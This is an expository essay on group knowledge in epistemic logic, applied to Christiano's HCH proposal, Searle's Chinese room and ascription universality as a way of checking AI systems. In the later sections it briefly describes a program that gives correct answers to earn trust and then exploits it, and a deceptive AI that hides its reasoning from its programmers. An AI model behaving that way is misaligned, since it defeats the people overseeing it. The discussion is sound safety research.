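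Baltag and Smets call a subgroup an "epistemic free-rider" if the rest of the group already has all its information. If everyone in a group had exactly the same information, all but one would be free-riders. A free-rider in this sense can still help a real team by noticing an inference that everyone else has missed. Models that assume logical omniscience leave out this contribution because they treat everyone as already knowing everything that follows from their information.

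They also ask whether a group knows how its knowledge compares with another's. In the standard model, a group with more information than another always has distributed knowledge that it has more. The group with less may be unaware of the difference, just as a hacking victim may not know that someone has copied all their files. Baltag and Smets accept that it is unrealistic for the better-informed group always to know that it has more information. This result no longer holds if agents don't always know what they don't know.

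### Knowledge limited to the members' questions

Boddy (2014), in *Epistemic Issues and Group Knowledge*, argues that neither common knowledge nor distributed knowledge matches what philosophers mean by group knowledge, partly because philosophers don't think a random set of people can know things as a group. Boddy's alternative, "collective knowledge", is distributed knowledge about questions the members have in common. It also requires the members to take an interest in one another's questions and to treat one another as sources of knowledge, so Ann and the stranger abroad would not have it.

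Baltag, Boddy and Smets, in *Group Knowledge in Interrogative Epistemology*, develop a closely related idea, a group's potential knowledge. They represent a person's questions by sorting the possible worlds into sets, with two worlds in the same set if all the person's questions have the same answers in both. They assume that people can learn only what bears on their own questions. A group's potential knowledge is whatever would become common knowledge if the members told one another everything they knew and each took in only the relevant part. It includes what is already common knowledge and never goes beyond distributed knowledge.

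Their main example is a two-member hiring committee. Alan is a philosopher who cannot judge proofs, and Betty is a logician who has no view on the candidates' philosophy. Both have read the references.

| | References (both know) | Philosophy (Alan knows) | Logic (Betty knows) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mary | 6 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

Alan and Betty have distributed knowledge that Mary has the higher total. But suppose Alan considers logic irrelevant to the job and Betty considers philosophy irrelevant. Each then disregards what the other reports, however long they talk. They can agree only on the scores for the references, where John is ahead, so he may get the job. Baltag and colleagues call this the "curse of the committee" and stress that it can happen to perfectly rational people.

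The curse arises in this example only if the committee members never ask which candidate is better overall. That is a strange assumption, because most hiring committees exist to answer that question. If Alan and Betty also wanted to know which candidate had the higher total, they would both learn that it was Mary, even under the model's own rules. Alan would take in that part of Betty's report and ignore the rest.

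The assumption about learning is also too strong if taken literally. Alan can hear that Mary scored ten for logic and remember it, whether or not he cares. The assumption is more believable as an account of which facts a group will use. Baltag and colleagues point out that geographers had noticed for centuries how well the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together. Scientists treated the fit as a coincidence because it answered none of their questions. In 1912 Alfred Wegener used it as evidence that the continents had drifted apart, but most scientists continued to dismiss it long afterwards. It would be odd to deny that the earlier geographers knew the shape of the coasts, but they had no question that made it relevant.

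Limiting group knowledge to the members' questions brings the logic closer to real groups, since a community's interests affect what it does with its information. The result is still potential knowledge, because it is what the members would learn if they shared their information. And since the questions belong to the individual members, the logic still assigns the same knowledge to the Library Committee and the Squash Club. To distinguish the two, a logician would have to assign questions to the committee and the club themselves, based on each group's purpose.

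## Whether anyone in an HCH tree knows its answer

HCH is a hypothetical method of answering questions in which many copies of one person divide up the reasoning, and each copy may see only a tiny part of it. The logic of distributed knowledge is poorly suited to groups that divide up reasoning.

### How HCH works

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*. Suppose Helen can consult a machine that answers each question exactly as she would, and the Helen it imitates can consult such a machine too, and so on. The result is a tree of copies of Helen. The root is the copy that gives the final answer, and a leaf is a copy that consults no one. If Helen passed on every question unchanged, the tree would never produce an answer, so she has to break hard questions into easier ones until she can answer them alone.

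Christiano proposed HCH as his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he called it problematic. He hoped to use it in training AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that some tasks, such as managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for one person to carry out or judge. Developers then have no examples of good performance to train a system on. If enough copies of Helen could manage the task together, their answers could serve as the examples.

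Christiano's definition doesn't say how long each copy may think. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, gives each worker 15 minutes and treats HCH as the limiting case with an unbounded number of workers. No copy has to read all the material. In Ought's scheme, a copy can receive a label that stands for a whole book and pass the label on without opening the book. Christiano and his co-authors likewise let the person look at small parts of a long document as needed.

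The plan is to train a model that gives the answers the tree would give, without running the tree, since nobody expects to make copies of a person. But it is easier to see who would know what if we imagine that the tree exists.

### Adding up a ledger

Someone asks Helen for the total of a nine-page ledger. Helen, at the root of the tree, asks each of three copies of herself for the total of three pages. Each of these copies asks three more copies, the leaves, to add up one page each.

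| Copy | Page totals from its leaves | Sum it sends to the root |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 7, 9 | 28 |
| B | 15, 4, 11 | 30 |
| C | 8, 20, 6 | 34 |

The root adds 28, 30 and 34 and reports that the ledger totals 92. Thirteen copies have taken part. Each leaf has seen one page, and the root and its three assistants have seen none.

The root understands the answer and believes it. If it also knows the answer, it knows it by testimony, like the captain of the Palau. Its informants are exactly as honest and as good at arithmetic as it is, which gives it an unusual reason to trust them. But Helen sometimes makes mistakes. If each copy does its part correctly 99 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, all thirteen are right only 88 percent of the time. In a tree of 1,000 copies that are each right 99.9 percent of the time, the figure falls to 37 percent. Ought also notes that the chance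 of at least one failure rises with the number of workers.

The tree could check its work by giving each page to a second leaf and telling it to add the figures from the bottom up. If the copies are exact and both leaves get the same instructions, the second should repeat any mistake the first made.

With enough checking, the root can know the total, so the readable ledger is not an example of a group knowing something that no member knows. It is an extreme example of dividing up the grounds for a conclusion, because a root with 15 minutes might not have time to look at every page of a long ledger, whereas the captain could at least go through the logbook afterwards.

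### A ledger that no copy can read

Now suppose the ledger and the questions and answers that the copies exchange are in a notation that Helen doesn't know. Each copy has a rulebook in English that lists which marks to write in response to which other marks. The rules carry out addition, and the root ends by writing the marks for 92. No copy believes that the ledger totals 92, because no copy knows that there is a ledger or that the marks stand for numbers.

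The root may still believe something about the answer. If a reliable person has told it that the rulebook works, the root can know that its marks correctly answer the question, whatever the question was. But this is like knowing that a sentence in a foreign language is true, because a friend who speaks the language says so, without knowing what the sentence says.

Some versions of Christiano's plan come fairly close to this. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes one version that lets each copy read as much as it has time for, and another that lets it read only messages from a fixed list. The second version is meant to protect copies from misleading arguments, threats and other messages that could turn them against the system. Christiano speculated that a list of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. A list of 10⁸ has room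 for every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Someone could, in principle, write down Helen's response to every message on the list in a table and use it in her place, and nobody would say that the table has beliefs.

A copy that reads two words understands them, unlike a copy with the unreadable ledger. But if the root sees only the words "ninety-two", it may not know what question they answer.

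### Gilbert, Bird and Lackey on the two ledgers

On Gilbert's account, thirteen copies that never meet don't believe anything as a group, whether or not they can read the ledger. Copy A and the root exchange a question and an answer, so perhaps those two are jointly committed to the view that the first three pages total 28. But the leaves never communicate with each other. Even if each pair that communicates is jointly committed, the thirteen are not committed as a group, as with the bridge inspectors whom an organiser hired separately.

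If Helen decided, before anyone copied her, to stand by whatever the root reports, every copy would remember making that decision. But it would be a personal decision, which each copy could cancel by changing its mind, and not a joint commitment.

The result would be different if thirteen human clerks did the same work after agreeing together to stand by the root's marks. Gilbert allows people to commit to a view before they know what it is, so the clerks could believe as a body that the ledger totals 92 even if none of them could read it. Their agreement would explain why they must not contradict the answer, but it would not make the sum more accurate or give anyone a reason to think it true.

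Bird's conditions fit the tree better, but only if we add to it. "The ledger totals 92" is a statement, and whoever asked for the total can act on it. But the tree as described has no way to catch mistakes. If the leaf with 15 on its page writes 51, the root reports 128 and no copy has any reason to object. Ought suggests a remedy for failures like this, which no copy can see from its own part of the tree. A copy can give a command that turns the whole record of questions and answers into data, then ask further copies to examine it. A tree that regularly did this would have a mechanism for promoting truth in Bird's sense.

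It is less clear that the tree would be a community. The copies do different jobs and the root depends on the others, which fits Bird's idea that divided labour binds a group together. But Bird's scientists build on one another's results for generations, whereas this tree answers one question and stops, so it looks more like an instrument belonging to whoever asked. A permanent service that kept answering questions and reused old answers would be more like a community.

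Whether the copies can read the ledger makes little difference to Bird's conditions. Lackey's definition of Bird's view would exclude the version with an unreadable ledger, because no copy can access the information that the ledger totals 92. But Bird himself doesn't always require such access, so he could accept that a permanent service knew the total without any copy believing it.

On Lackey's own account, the answer depends on whether the root is the only operative member. The root decides what the tree reports, and a leaf resembles a clerk who supplies figures to a board of directors. If only the root is operative, as in Lackey's example of a dictatorship, one believer is enough for the readable ledger. But a leaf's figure does change what the tree reports, so the leaves might count as operative too. If all thirteen copies are operative, only one of them, about 8 percent, believes that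 the ledger totals 92, which is hardly a significant percentage. Treating only the root as operative is more natural, since the leaves have no say in whether the root accepts what they send.

Lackey's condition about disclosure matters more here than in most groups, because the copies send one another so little information. Suppose a leaf can't tell whether a smudged figure is a 1 or a 7, takes it for a 1 and reports a page total of 11 without mentioning the smudge. The root has good reason to believe that the overall total is 92. If the leaf had disclosed the smudge, the root would have known that the total might equally well be 98. On Lackey's account the group lacks justification, even though the root, its only operative member, has done nothing wrong.

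In the case of the unreadable ledger, no operative member believes the answer, so the group doesn't believe it either. The copies may not even be in a position to know it. Lackey could find out about her friend's crime by opening the envelope, but the copies could share every mark on every page and still not learn what the marks mean.

### Dividing pages and dividing the work

Distributed knowledge requires neither a meeting nor an operative member. In the readable ledger, each possible world is one way the nine pages could read. The leaf with page 1 rules out every world in which page 1 is different, and the other leaves do the same for their pages. This leaves only the world in which all nine pages read as they actually do, where the total is 92. The leaves therefore have distributed knowledge of the total before the root has heard from anyone.

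The root ends up knowing much less than the leaves know between them. After the full exchange of information that Ågotnes and Wáng describe, it would know every figure on every page. In HCH it learns only three sums, which a vast number of different ledgers could produce.

Now give every copy all nine pages, and divide only the adding. The copies are identical and have the same information about the ledger. They receive different questions, but "What do pages 1 to 3 add up to?" reveals nothing about the figures. So if one copy can't tell world s from world t, no other copy can either:

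s ~1 t ↔ s ~2 t ↔ … ↔ s ~13 t

The group's relation ~G is the intersection of its members' relations. Since all thirteen are the same, ~G is just ~1, and for every statement φ:

D_G φ ↔ K_1 φ

The thirteen copies have distributed knowledge of exactly what one copy knows alone, and adding more copies would not change this. The model also assumes logical omniscience, so that one copy knows that the ledger totals 92, even if in reality it would run out of time on page 2.

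In Ought's own example, the root has to work out 351 × 5019 and asks another copy for 300 × 5019, so the copies divide computation rather than pages. The logic can represent a division of pages but not of computation, because every copy in the model knows all mathematical truths from the start. Each copy therefore knows the product, 1,761,669, without consulting the others.

With the unreadable ledger, whether the copies have distributed knowledge that the total is 92 depends on which worlds the logician includes. If the marks mean the same thing in every world, anyone who can see them rules out all the other totals, so the copies have this knowledge even though they understand none of the figures. If the marks stand for other numbers in some worlds, and nothing the copies know excludes those worlds, the copies don't have it.

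### What a logic for copies with little time would need

*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* distinguishes implicit knowledge, which is everything an agent's information implies, from explicit knowledge, which the agent can compute and use. In the paper, an agent gets explicit knowledge by applying deduction rules. A copy that holds all nine pages knows the total implicitly, but knows it explicitly only if it can derive the total with its rules.

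Limits on resources don't help unless they apply to reasoning. Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev (2024), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents*, give agents budgets for buying facts from a reliable source. In their example, three countries want to know something about the universe that only a telescope can reveal. The countries have 15, 10 and 5 units of resources, and the telescope would cost them 30, 20 and 30 units respectively. None can afford it alone, but the first two can pay 10 units each and build it in the second country. This logic could describe a copy that has time to read only one page, but not one that has time for only two additions, because it assumes perfect reasoners, for whom tautologies cost nothing. They note that many other logics charge agents for making inferences.

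Agents can also differ in how well they reason. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2023) gives an abstract example, which we can illustrate with a boiler. When the boiler is on, Bob hears it and knows that it is on. When it is off, he hears nothing, but he fails to think "if it were on, I would know". Carol can't hear the boiler but reasons perfectly. If Bob tells her everything he knows and doesn't mention the boiler, she can work out that it is off and tell him so. The usual definition doesn't count this as group knowledge, because when the boiler is off, neither Bob nor Carol has ruled out that it is on.

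Crescenzi also proves that some groups contain two reasoners who each draw inferences that the other can't, so no single member could replace the pair. That can't happen in a tree of identical copies, because any copy could make every inference that another makes if it had the same information and enough time. Helen lacks the time, but Crescenzi's model puts no limit on time.

A suitable model would have to represent what each copy has worked out so far, limit the steps it can take, and let it send results to other copies. Suppose each copy can do two additions. Adding nine page totals takes eight additions, so a copy that received all nine could combine only three of them. But copies A, B and C can each add three of the totals, and the root can then add their three results. Such a model would show why four copies can find the total when one can't. It would also represent the root as explicitly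 knowing the total at the end, so dividing the computation doesn't by itself produce knowledge that no individual has.

### Searle's room

The unreadable ledger resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky later drew on in criticising Christiano's plans. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands language. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

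According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects to inferring that a whole lacks understanding because its parts do. He thinks the mistake is even clearer when many people share the work. Dneprov's Soviet science-fiction story *The Game* (1961) had already described such a case. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours according to rules. Professor Zarubin later tells them that they have translated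 a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them speaks Portuguese. He takes this to show that machines can't think. One delegate objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts either, but Zarubin only mocks the idea that "superthoughts" filled the air.

The objection is sound, but it gives no reason to think that the stadium understood anything. In the story, the last word of the translation came out as nonsense because someone had left early or broken the rules. The delegates had no way to notice the mistake, but Zarubin saw it as soon as he read the result and could supply the right word. If anyone learned what the sentence meant from the process, it was a reader outside it.

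### From understanding to knowing

Searle's premise about the man in the room extends easily to knowledge. If Helen doesn't understand what her marks mean, she doesn't believe what they express, and so she doesn't know it. The argument applies only to the unreadable ledger, since with the readable one every copy understands its own question and answer.

His reply about memorising carries over less well. It assumes that moving the whole system into one head doesn't change what is understood. With the readable ledger, the move would greatly change what is known, because one Helen with enough time to do all thirteen jobs would see all nine pages and know the total without relying on anyone. In the tree, no copy has both the conclusion and its grounds. So even if one person would know something after doing all the work, we can't assume that anyone knows it when many people share the work. With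 the unreadable ledger, Helen still wouldn't know the total after the move, but this shows only that Helen herself doesn't know it, which the defender of the systems reply already accepts.

Even if the systems reply is right about understanding, it doesn't settle who knows the answer. A fluent speaker of Chinese can understand a question about a ledger and still answer it wrongly, or guess correctly. To know the answer, a system that understands the question must also have a true answer, on good grounds and not by luck. A tree with no checks might understand every word and still fail to meet those conditions.

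The adding rules also give the system little that could count as understanding. Defenders of the systems reply usually have in mind a room that can talk about anything. David Cole, for example, supposes that people ask the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, and Cole takes this as a sign that running the program has created a separate mind. The copies' rulebook, by contrast, can produce only sums. Searle mentions an adding machine that people say "knows how" to add. He calls this a metaphor and says it comes naturally because tools extend their users' purposes. The thirteen copies with their rulebook are an adding machine made of people, so anyone who thinks they collectively know the total should explain why a pocket calculator doesn't know it too.

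Someone who accepts Bird's account might answer that knowledge depends on an output's function, and that the word is meant literally. But Bird's account attributes knowledge to a community that checks and uses results. By that standard, the accountant's office that uses the adding machine would be the knower, as would the office that uses the copies.

Cole's suggestion is more interesting for a tree that can answer all kinds of questions. If running that tree created a separate mind, an obvious candidate would be the mind Helen would have after thinking for years. *Intuition* gives a reason to doubt that the tree would match her. Many skills, such as a chess player's ability to see at a glance that a position is promising, come only from long experience. A copy that works for a short time can't acquire such a skill or receive one in a message from another copy. The tree can begin with an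 expert but can't add much to her expertise. So even if Helen would know something after years of study, that is weak evidence that a tree of short-lived Helens knows it.

### When there is only an imitation

In practice, a trained model would take the place of the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the training process. A person answers questions with the help of a model, and developers train the model to imitate the answers that the two produce together. They then repeat the process with the improved model. At first the model is useless and the person answers only easy questions. Once the model can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

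Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies. They add that the breakdown into smaller questions is only an artifact of training, and that the model will generally reach its answers in some other way. Imitating the tree also doesn't guarantee matching its abilities. According to Arbital's page, a version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm can't be more capable than the algorithm.

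Suppose someone gives such a model the ledger and it answers "92". No leaf has added up page 1, and no copy has reported 28. It may be true that an HCH tree would have answered 92, but no such tree exists to know the total. Nor does anyone know it by testimony, as the root did, because no one has told anyone anything about the pages. The reader of the answer can still come to know the total, much as people learn sums from calculators. That takes good reason to trust the model, which requires both that a real tree would have been trustworthy and that the model imitates it accurately on the question at hand.

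Experiments by Christiano and colleagues show that the process needs little human knowledge of the answers. They trained models on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place and broke the questions into smaller ones. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers. The researchers could check the answers because an ordinary program could compute them. No such program exists for the tasks HCH is meant for, and Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can break real tasks into suitable parts.

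The imitation also gives a single model all of the material, which the tree divides among its members. In these experiments, the part that broke up the questions never saw all of the material, but the model took in all of it before answering. A model built this way would receive all nine pages of the ledger. If it can know things at all, it is a single knower with both the conclusion and the grounds for it, so describing it requires no theory of group knowledge. Whether it can know things depends on who is right in the dispute between Searle and his critics, which Christiano's way of comparing beliefs is designed to avoid.

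There may still be a group around the model, such as a company that tests it and relies on its answers. If an accountant at the company reads "92" and has good reason to trust it, the accountant knows the total, and on Lackey's account the company can know it too if the accountant is the operative member. If the company's software instead copies the figure straight into a tax return that nobody reads, Bird could say that the company knows the total, provided its checks on the model are good enough. Lackey would have to say that the company doesn't know the total, even though its return is correct.

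## Christiano's test: comparing beliefs without defining knowledge

Bird and Lackey could disagree indefinitely about whether a company knows the total on a tax return that nobody has read. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) looked for a way to assess HCH without settling such disputes. He wanted to find out whether a large enough tree of people could match any other reasoning process, or whether some reasoning works in ways that people can't follow. In the second case, a tree used to check an AI system could fail, because the system might use facts that the tree had missed.

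### Why he compared beliefs

Baltag and Smets compare groups by which possible worlds each can rule out. Their logic treats reasoners who draw different conclusions from the same data as equally well informed, but Christiano was mainly interested in such reasoners. He wrote that he had "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief", so he compared sets of beliefs instead. A belief here is an estimate of some quantity, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability.

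No realistic system could estimate every quantity more accurately than a less-informed one, because even a true and relevant fact makes some estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on 5. Someone who learns only that the number is odd raises the probability of a 5 from 1/6 to 1/3, which is more accurate, but also raises the probability of a 1 by the same amount, which is less accurate.

### How to ascribe beliefs

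Christiano finds out what the tree believes by asking it. If someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes and the tree answers "probably", it believes that there probably are. He admits that this method would miss the beliefs of a Spanish speaker questioned in English, or of someone who lied.

He is much more generous to the tree's rivals, which can be any computation at all. He considers several ways to work out what a computation believes:

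- One can put questions to it in some code and decode its answers.
- One can assume that it has a goal and ask which beliefs would make sense of its behaviour. A chess program's moves may show that it believes a certain line of play wins for Black, if it is trying to win. If it is trying to play like a person, the same moves show what it believes people would do.
- One can ask what its output depends on. If a program prints 1 for the number 113,327 but would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime, then it "knows" that the number is prime.

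The last method has the same difficulty as the logicians' theorem, because 113,327 is necessarily prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make that "would have" precise.

Christiano requires the tree to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable method ascribes to its rival, or to any part of that rival, so he doesn't choose between these methods. A method is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself. A method that added up the ledger and then ascribed belief in the total to a thermostat would be unreasonable, because the method would have done all the arithmetic.

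In the comments, a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that people may ascribe such beliefs to it if they like, or even beliefs about which operations please God. Ascribing arbitrary beliefs to a program doesn't make it harder for the tree to compete with. A rival system is hard to match only when it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate.

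### Epistemic dominance

Christiano then brings in an evaluator, who has beliefs of her own and compares the other two sets. One set of beliefs, E1, dominates another, E2, from her point of view if this equation holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

- E stands for the evaluator's own expectations.
- E1[X] is the first system's estimate of X. Here the first system is the tree, and E2 belongs to its rival.
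- Φ(E1, E2) is any piece of information about the two sets of beliefs.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

In words, the evaluator's estimate of X is her best guess at the tree's estimate of X, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs.

Let X be 1 if the ledger totals 92 and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the evaluator learns that the tree's estimate of the probability is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.9. Because she now knows the tree's estimate, the right-hand side is 0.6, so her own estimate must also be 0.6. She doesn't average the two estimates to get 0.75, because she trusts that the tree's estimate already accounts for whatever led the rival to 0.9.

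If she learns only that the rival's estimate is 0.9, that may be good evidence that the tree's estimate is high too. She should then raise her own estimate by as much as she raises her guess of the tree's.

The requirement that properties be "nice" rules out paradoxes. Suppose X is 1 if the tree's own estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator learns that the estimate is exactly 0.4, she can be certain that X is 1, so she can't adopt the tree's estimate. Christiano therefore lets Φ include only properties that one could confirm by checking finitely many estimates to limited precision. For example, the evaluator might learn that the estimate is between 0.49 and 0.51. She may then be unsure whether it is below one half, so her own estimate can be close to 0.5, like the tree's.

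Dominance also depends on how a system reaches its answers. Two programs might give the same correct answer, one by working it out and the other because a programmer typed in a guess. An evaluator who knows this would trust only the first. Like justification in the traditional analysis of knowledge, dominance thus excludes answers that are right by luck.

No single system can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems, A[C], each with resources suited to a computation C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, while in the practical version it can also examine C for hints. He hoped that A[C] would need only slightly more power than C. For example, one version of HCH might dominate a copy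 of itself whose budget is smaller by a constant factor.

### What happens to the question of who knows

Christiano's test checks only whether the tree's answers are as good as its rival's. It leaves open whether the tree, or any copy, knows anything. But the way he ascribes beliefs matters for the example of the two ledgers that Helen's copies added up.

With the unreadable ledger, the result depends on the language of the questions. If the evaluator asks in the ledger's own notation, the tree counts as believing that the total is 92, although no copy does. If she asks in English, Helen can only say that she doesn't know. But if the same tree is the rival instead of the system under test, the evaluator may decode its marks, and it then counts as believing that the total is 92. Since the tree can have the belief in one role and lack it in the other, the test can't be a theory of what the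 tree really believes. Christiano doesn't offer it as one, and he doubts that even a person has a single set of "real" beliefs.

The tree can fail the test when information stays in one part of it. In the example of the smudged figure, the tree reports 92 with near certainty, while the leaf that didn't report the smudge has reason to think that 98 is just as likely. An evaluator who learned of both beliefs would not rely on the tree's, so the tree doesn't dominate its own leaf. The tree might well mention the smudge if she asked about it directly, but it would still fail, because that answer would give her reason to doubt its answer about the total.

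Evan Hubinger's version of the property, in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), fits this case more directly. It requires a system's stated beliefs to contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to that system. Christiano replied that this differs from his definition but is probably the better approach in the long run.

Lackey's disclosure condition has a similar effect, but she also requires operative members to believe the conclusion, whereas Christiano requires nothing of the copies. His test counts information only if it is reflected in the answers, regardless of who holds it, and Bird could accept that more easily than Lackey could.

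### Deduction and simulation

Christiano tested the idea on computations that search for a program that has answered past questions correctly, then use it to answer new ones. In his simplest example, the program reasons from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can see the past questions and follow the program's deductions, so it can work out how well the axioms predicted what happened. By Bayes's theorem, good predictions make the axioms more likely to be true. HCH can then repeat the deductions and reach the program's conclusions itself.

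Suppose HCH initially gives the axiom about Bob a 1 percent chance of being true. If it is true, it will correctly predict whether he is bluffing in 90 percent of poker hands. Otherwise, it will do no better than a coin toss. After ten correct predictions in a row, the axiom has a 78 percent chance of being true, and after twenty, a 99.9 percent chance. The low starting figure is important because a search through thousands of axioms will turn up a few that fit ten hands by luck.

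The other main example is a program that answers questions by simulating physics. HCH can confirm the program's laws of motion in the same way. But if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, we can arguably credit it with many beliefs about them. HCH has to recover those beliefs from a list of atoms. Christiano suggests that it could search for "bridging" hypotheses about, for example, what arrangement of atoms amounts to Bob being angry. A hypothesis gains support if it explains other things HCH already knows about people. He hopes that finding the right one isn't much harder than finding the laws of motion.

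Christiano was more worried about programs that work well though no one can explain why. He imagines one that fills in a large table of numbers to forecast whether the stock market will rise. Each row stands for an unnamed proposition, and each entry gives the probability that two of the propositions are both true. Certain rules limit which tables are possible, and the program picks the one that scores highest on a mathematical measure. HCH could easily learn that the forecasts are good, but it would be much harder to learn what the other rows stand for and whether to believe them.

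Christiano suggests that HCH should look for a single explanation of why the table obeys the rules and why the forecasts succeed. If the rows describe real features of the economy, that would explain both. A single explanation may be simpler than two separate ones, and so more probable. He calls this discussion speculative, and it is the weakest part of his case because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers such an example.

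### Ramanujan's intuition

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether the tree could match a mathematician who couldn't explain his methods. Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and others have since proved almost all of them correct. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. When the friend asked how, Ramanujan said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

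Helen's copies could easily check the solution. The street has 288 houses and the house is number 204, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and those from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason to think that it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them. The tree would apparently have to reproduce those intuitions to dominate a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did.

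Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition simply because it works. A copy can ask how often the program has been right before, and the tree can then adopt the program's estimate for a new theorem. The tree would trust the program much as the captain of the Palau trusts the head of navigation. This is a good reply for the practical version of the test, in which the tree can examine the program, but it doesn't help the idealised version, in which the tree has no access to the program's record.

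The reply also has a limit that Christiano pointed out. A good record supports the hypothesis that the program's statements are true, but it equally supports the hypothesis that they are true only when someone can check them. The first hypothesis is usually simpler, but a program with its own aims might give correct answers to earn people's trust and then exploit it. In that case the program has information that its record doesn't reveal, and the tree has to find that information to dominate the program.

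### The cost of understanding a program

Wei Dai, commenting on Zhu's question, assumed that the tree would have to work out why the theorem-prover works and then reason in the same way. That could take far more computation than running it. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 steps and the tree has 10,000 steps available. If the number of steps needed to understand a program is the square of the number needed to run it, the tree needs a million, and the shortfall grows for programs that run longer.

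Another commenter proposed that the tree could label as problematic any program it can't understand within its budget. That would protect people from hidden facts, but they would have to give up many useful programs, perhaps including the one that reasons like Ramanujan. Christiano answered that the tree needs to find out only which facts a program "knows", which may take much less work than understanding it completely. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't. Dai's objection still applies to programs that know a great deal, the ones Christiano most wanted the tree to check.

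### Dominance depends on the evaluator

Any tree can fail the test if the evaluator has a secret. Suppose she rolls a die, sees a 4 and tells nobody. She is certain of the result, but the tree's estimate of the probability that she rolled a 4 can only be 1/6. She therefore can't rely on that estimate, so the tree doesn't dominate even a system as simple as a pocket calculator.

One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* suggested a weaker condition: once the evaluator has heard the tree's estimate of X, learning more about the two systems' beliefs should not change her own estimate. Christiano answered with an abstract counterexample, which we can illustrate with ledgers. The evaluator tosses a coin, and X is the total of the first ledger if it lands heads and of the second if it lands tails. The tree has worked out the totals, 92 and 60, but doesn't know about the toss, so it estimates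 X as 76. The evaluator knows that the coin landed heads, so hearing the tree's total for the first ledger will change her estimate to 92. The tree therefore fails the weaker condition as well, even though the toss is the only thing it doesn't know about.

The problem is more serious if the copies may exchange only short messages from a fixed list, because they then can't do anything that Helen can do only with a longer text in front of her. An evaluator who has those abilities won't find the tree universal. Christiano suggests judging such a tree from the viewpoint of someone less well informed, such as a person who knows little chemistry. He thinks people should be fairly happy to learn that an AI system would look safe from that viewpoint, even though it might cause a disaster that any chemist could foresee. A commenter saw no reason to trust a viewpoint less informed than one's own, and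 Christiano agreed that a good definition shouldn't lead to such conclusions. Although he had set out to avoid defining justified belief directly, he hoped that someone would eventually do so and remove the need for an evaluator.

### What counts as a reasonable ascription

Another commenter objected that a system's beliefs can't be determined from its outputs alone, because the same behaviour fits different beliefs combined with different kinds of irrationality. The objection is weaker against Christiano because he requires the tree to compete with all the reasonable interpretations, so he doesn't have to pick the right one. It does show how much his definition depends on the word "reasonable", which he calls its biggest source of informality.

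Hubinger found a case that a natural reading of the word would miss. Suppose a deceptive AI system hides its reasoning from its programmers, and someone then replaces it with a table of the answers it would have given to each question. The table does no reasoning, so it seems to have no hidden beliefs, but its answers are just as deceptive. Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that the tree should have to dominate the whole process that produced the table. This deals with the example but makes the test much harder to apply, because people would need to understand a system's training as well as the finished system.

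### From universality to latent knowledge

Christiano had described ascription universality as a preliminary definition, and two years later he was working on a different approach. In *My research methodology* (2021), he explains how methods like HCH might fail. An AI system could build its model of the world through a search so long that nobody could divide it into pieces for assistants to check. The model might predict what a camera will show and also represent facts the camera doesn't capture, such as which program is running on a computer. People who asked the assistants about those facts would get no useful answer.

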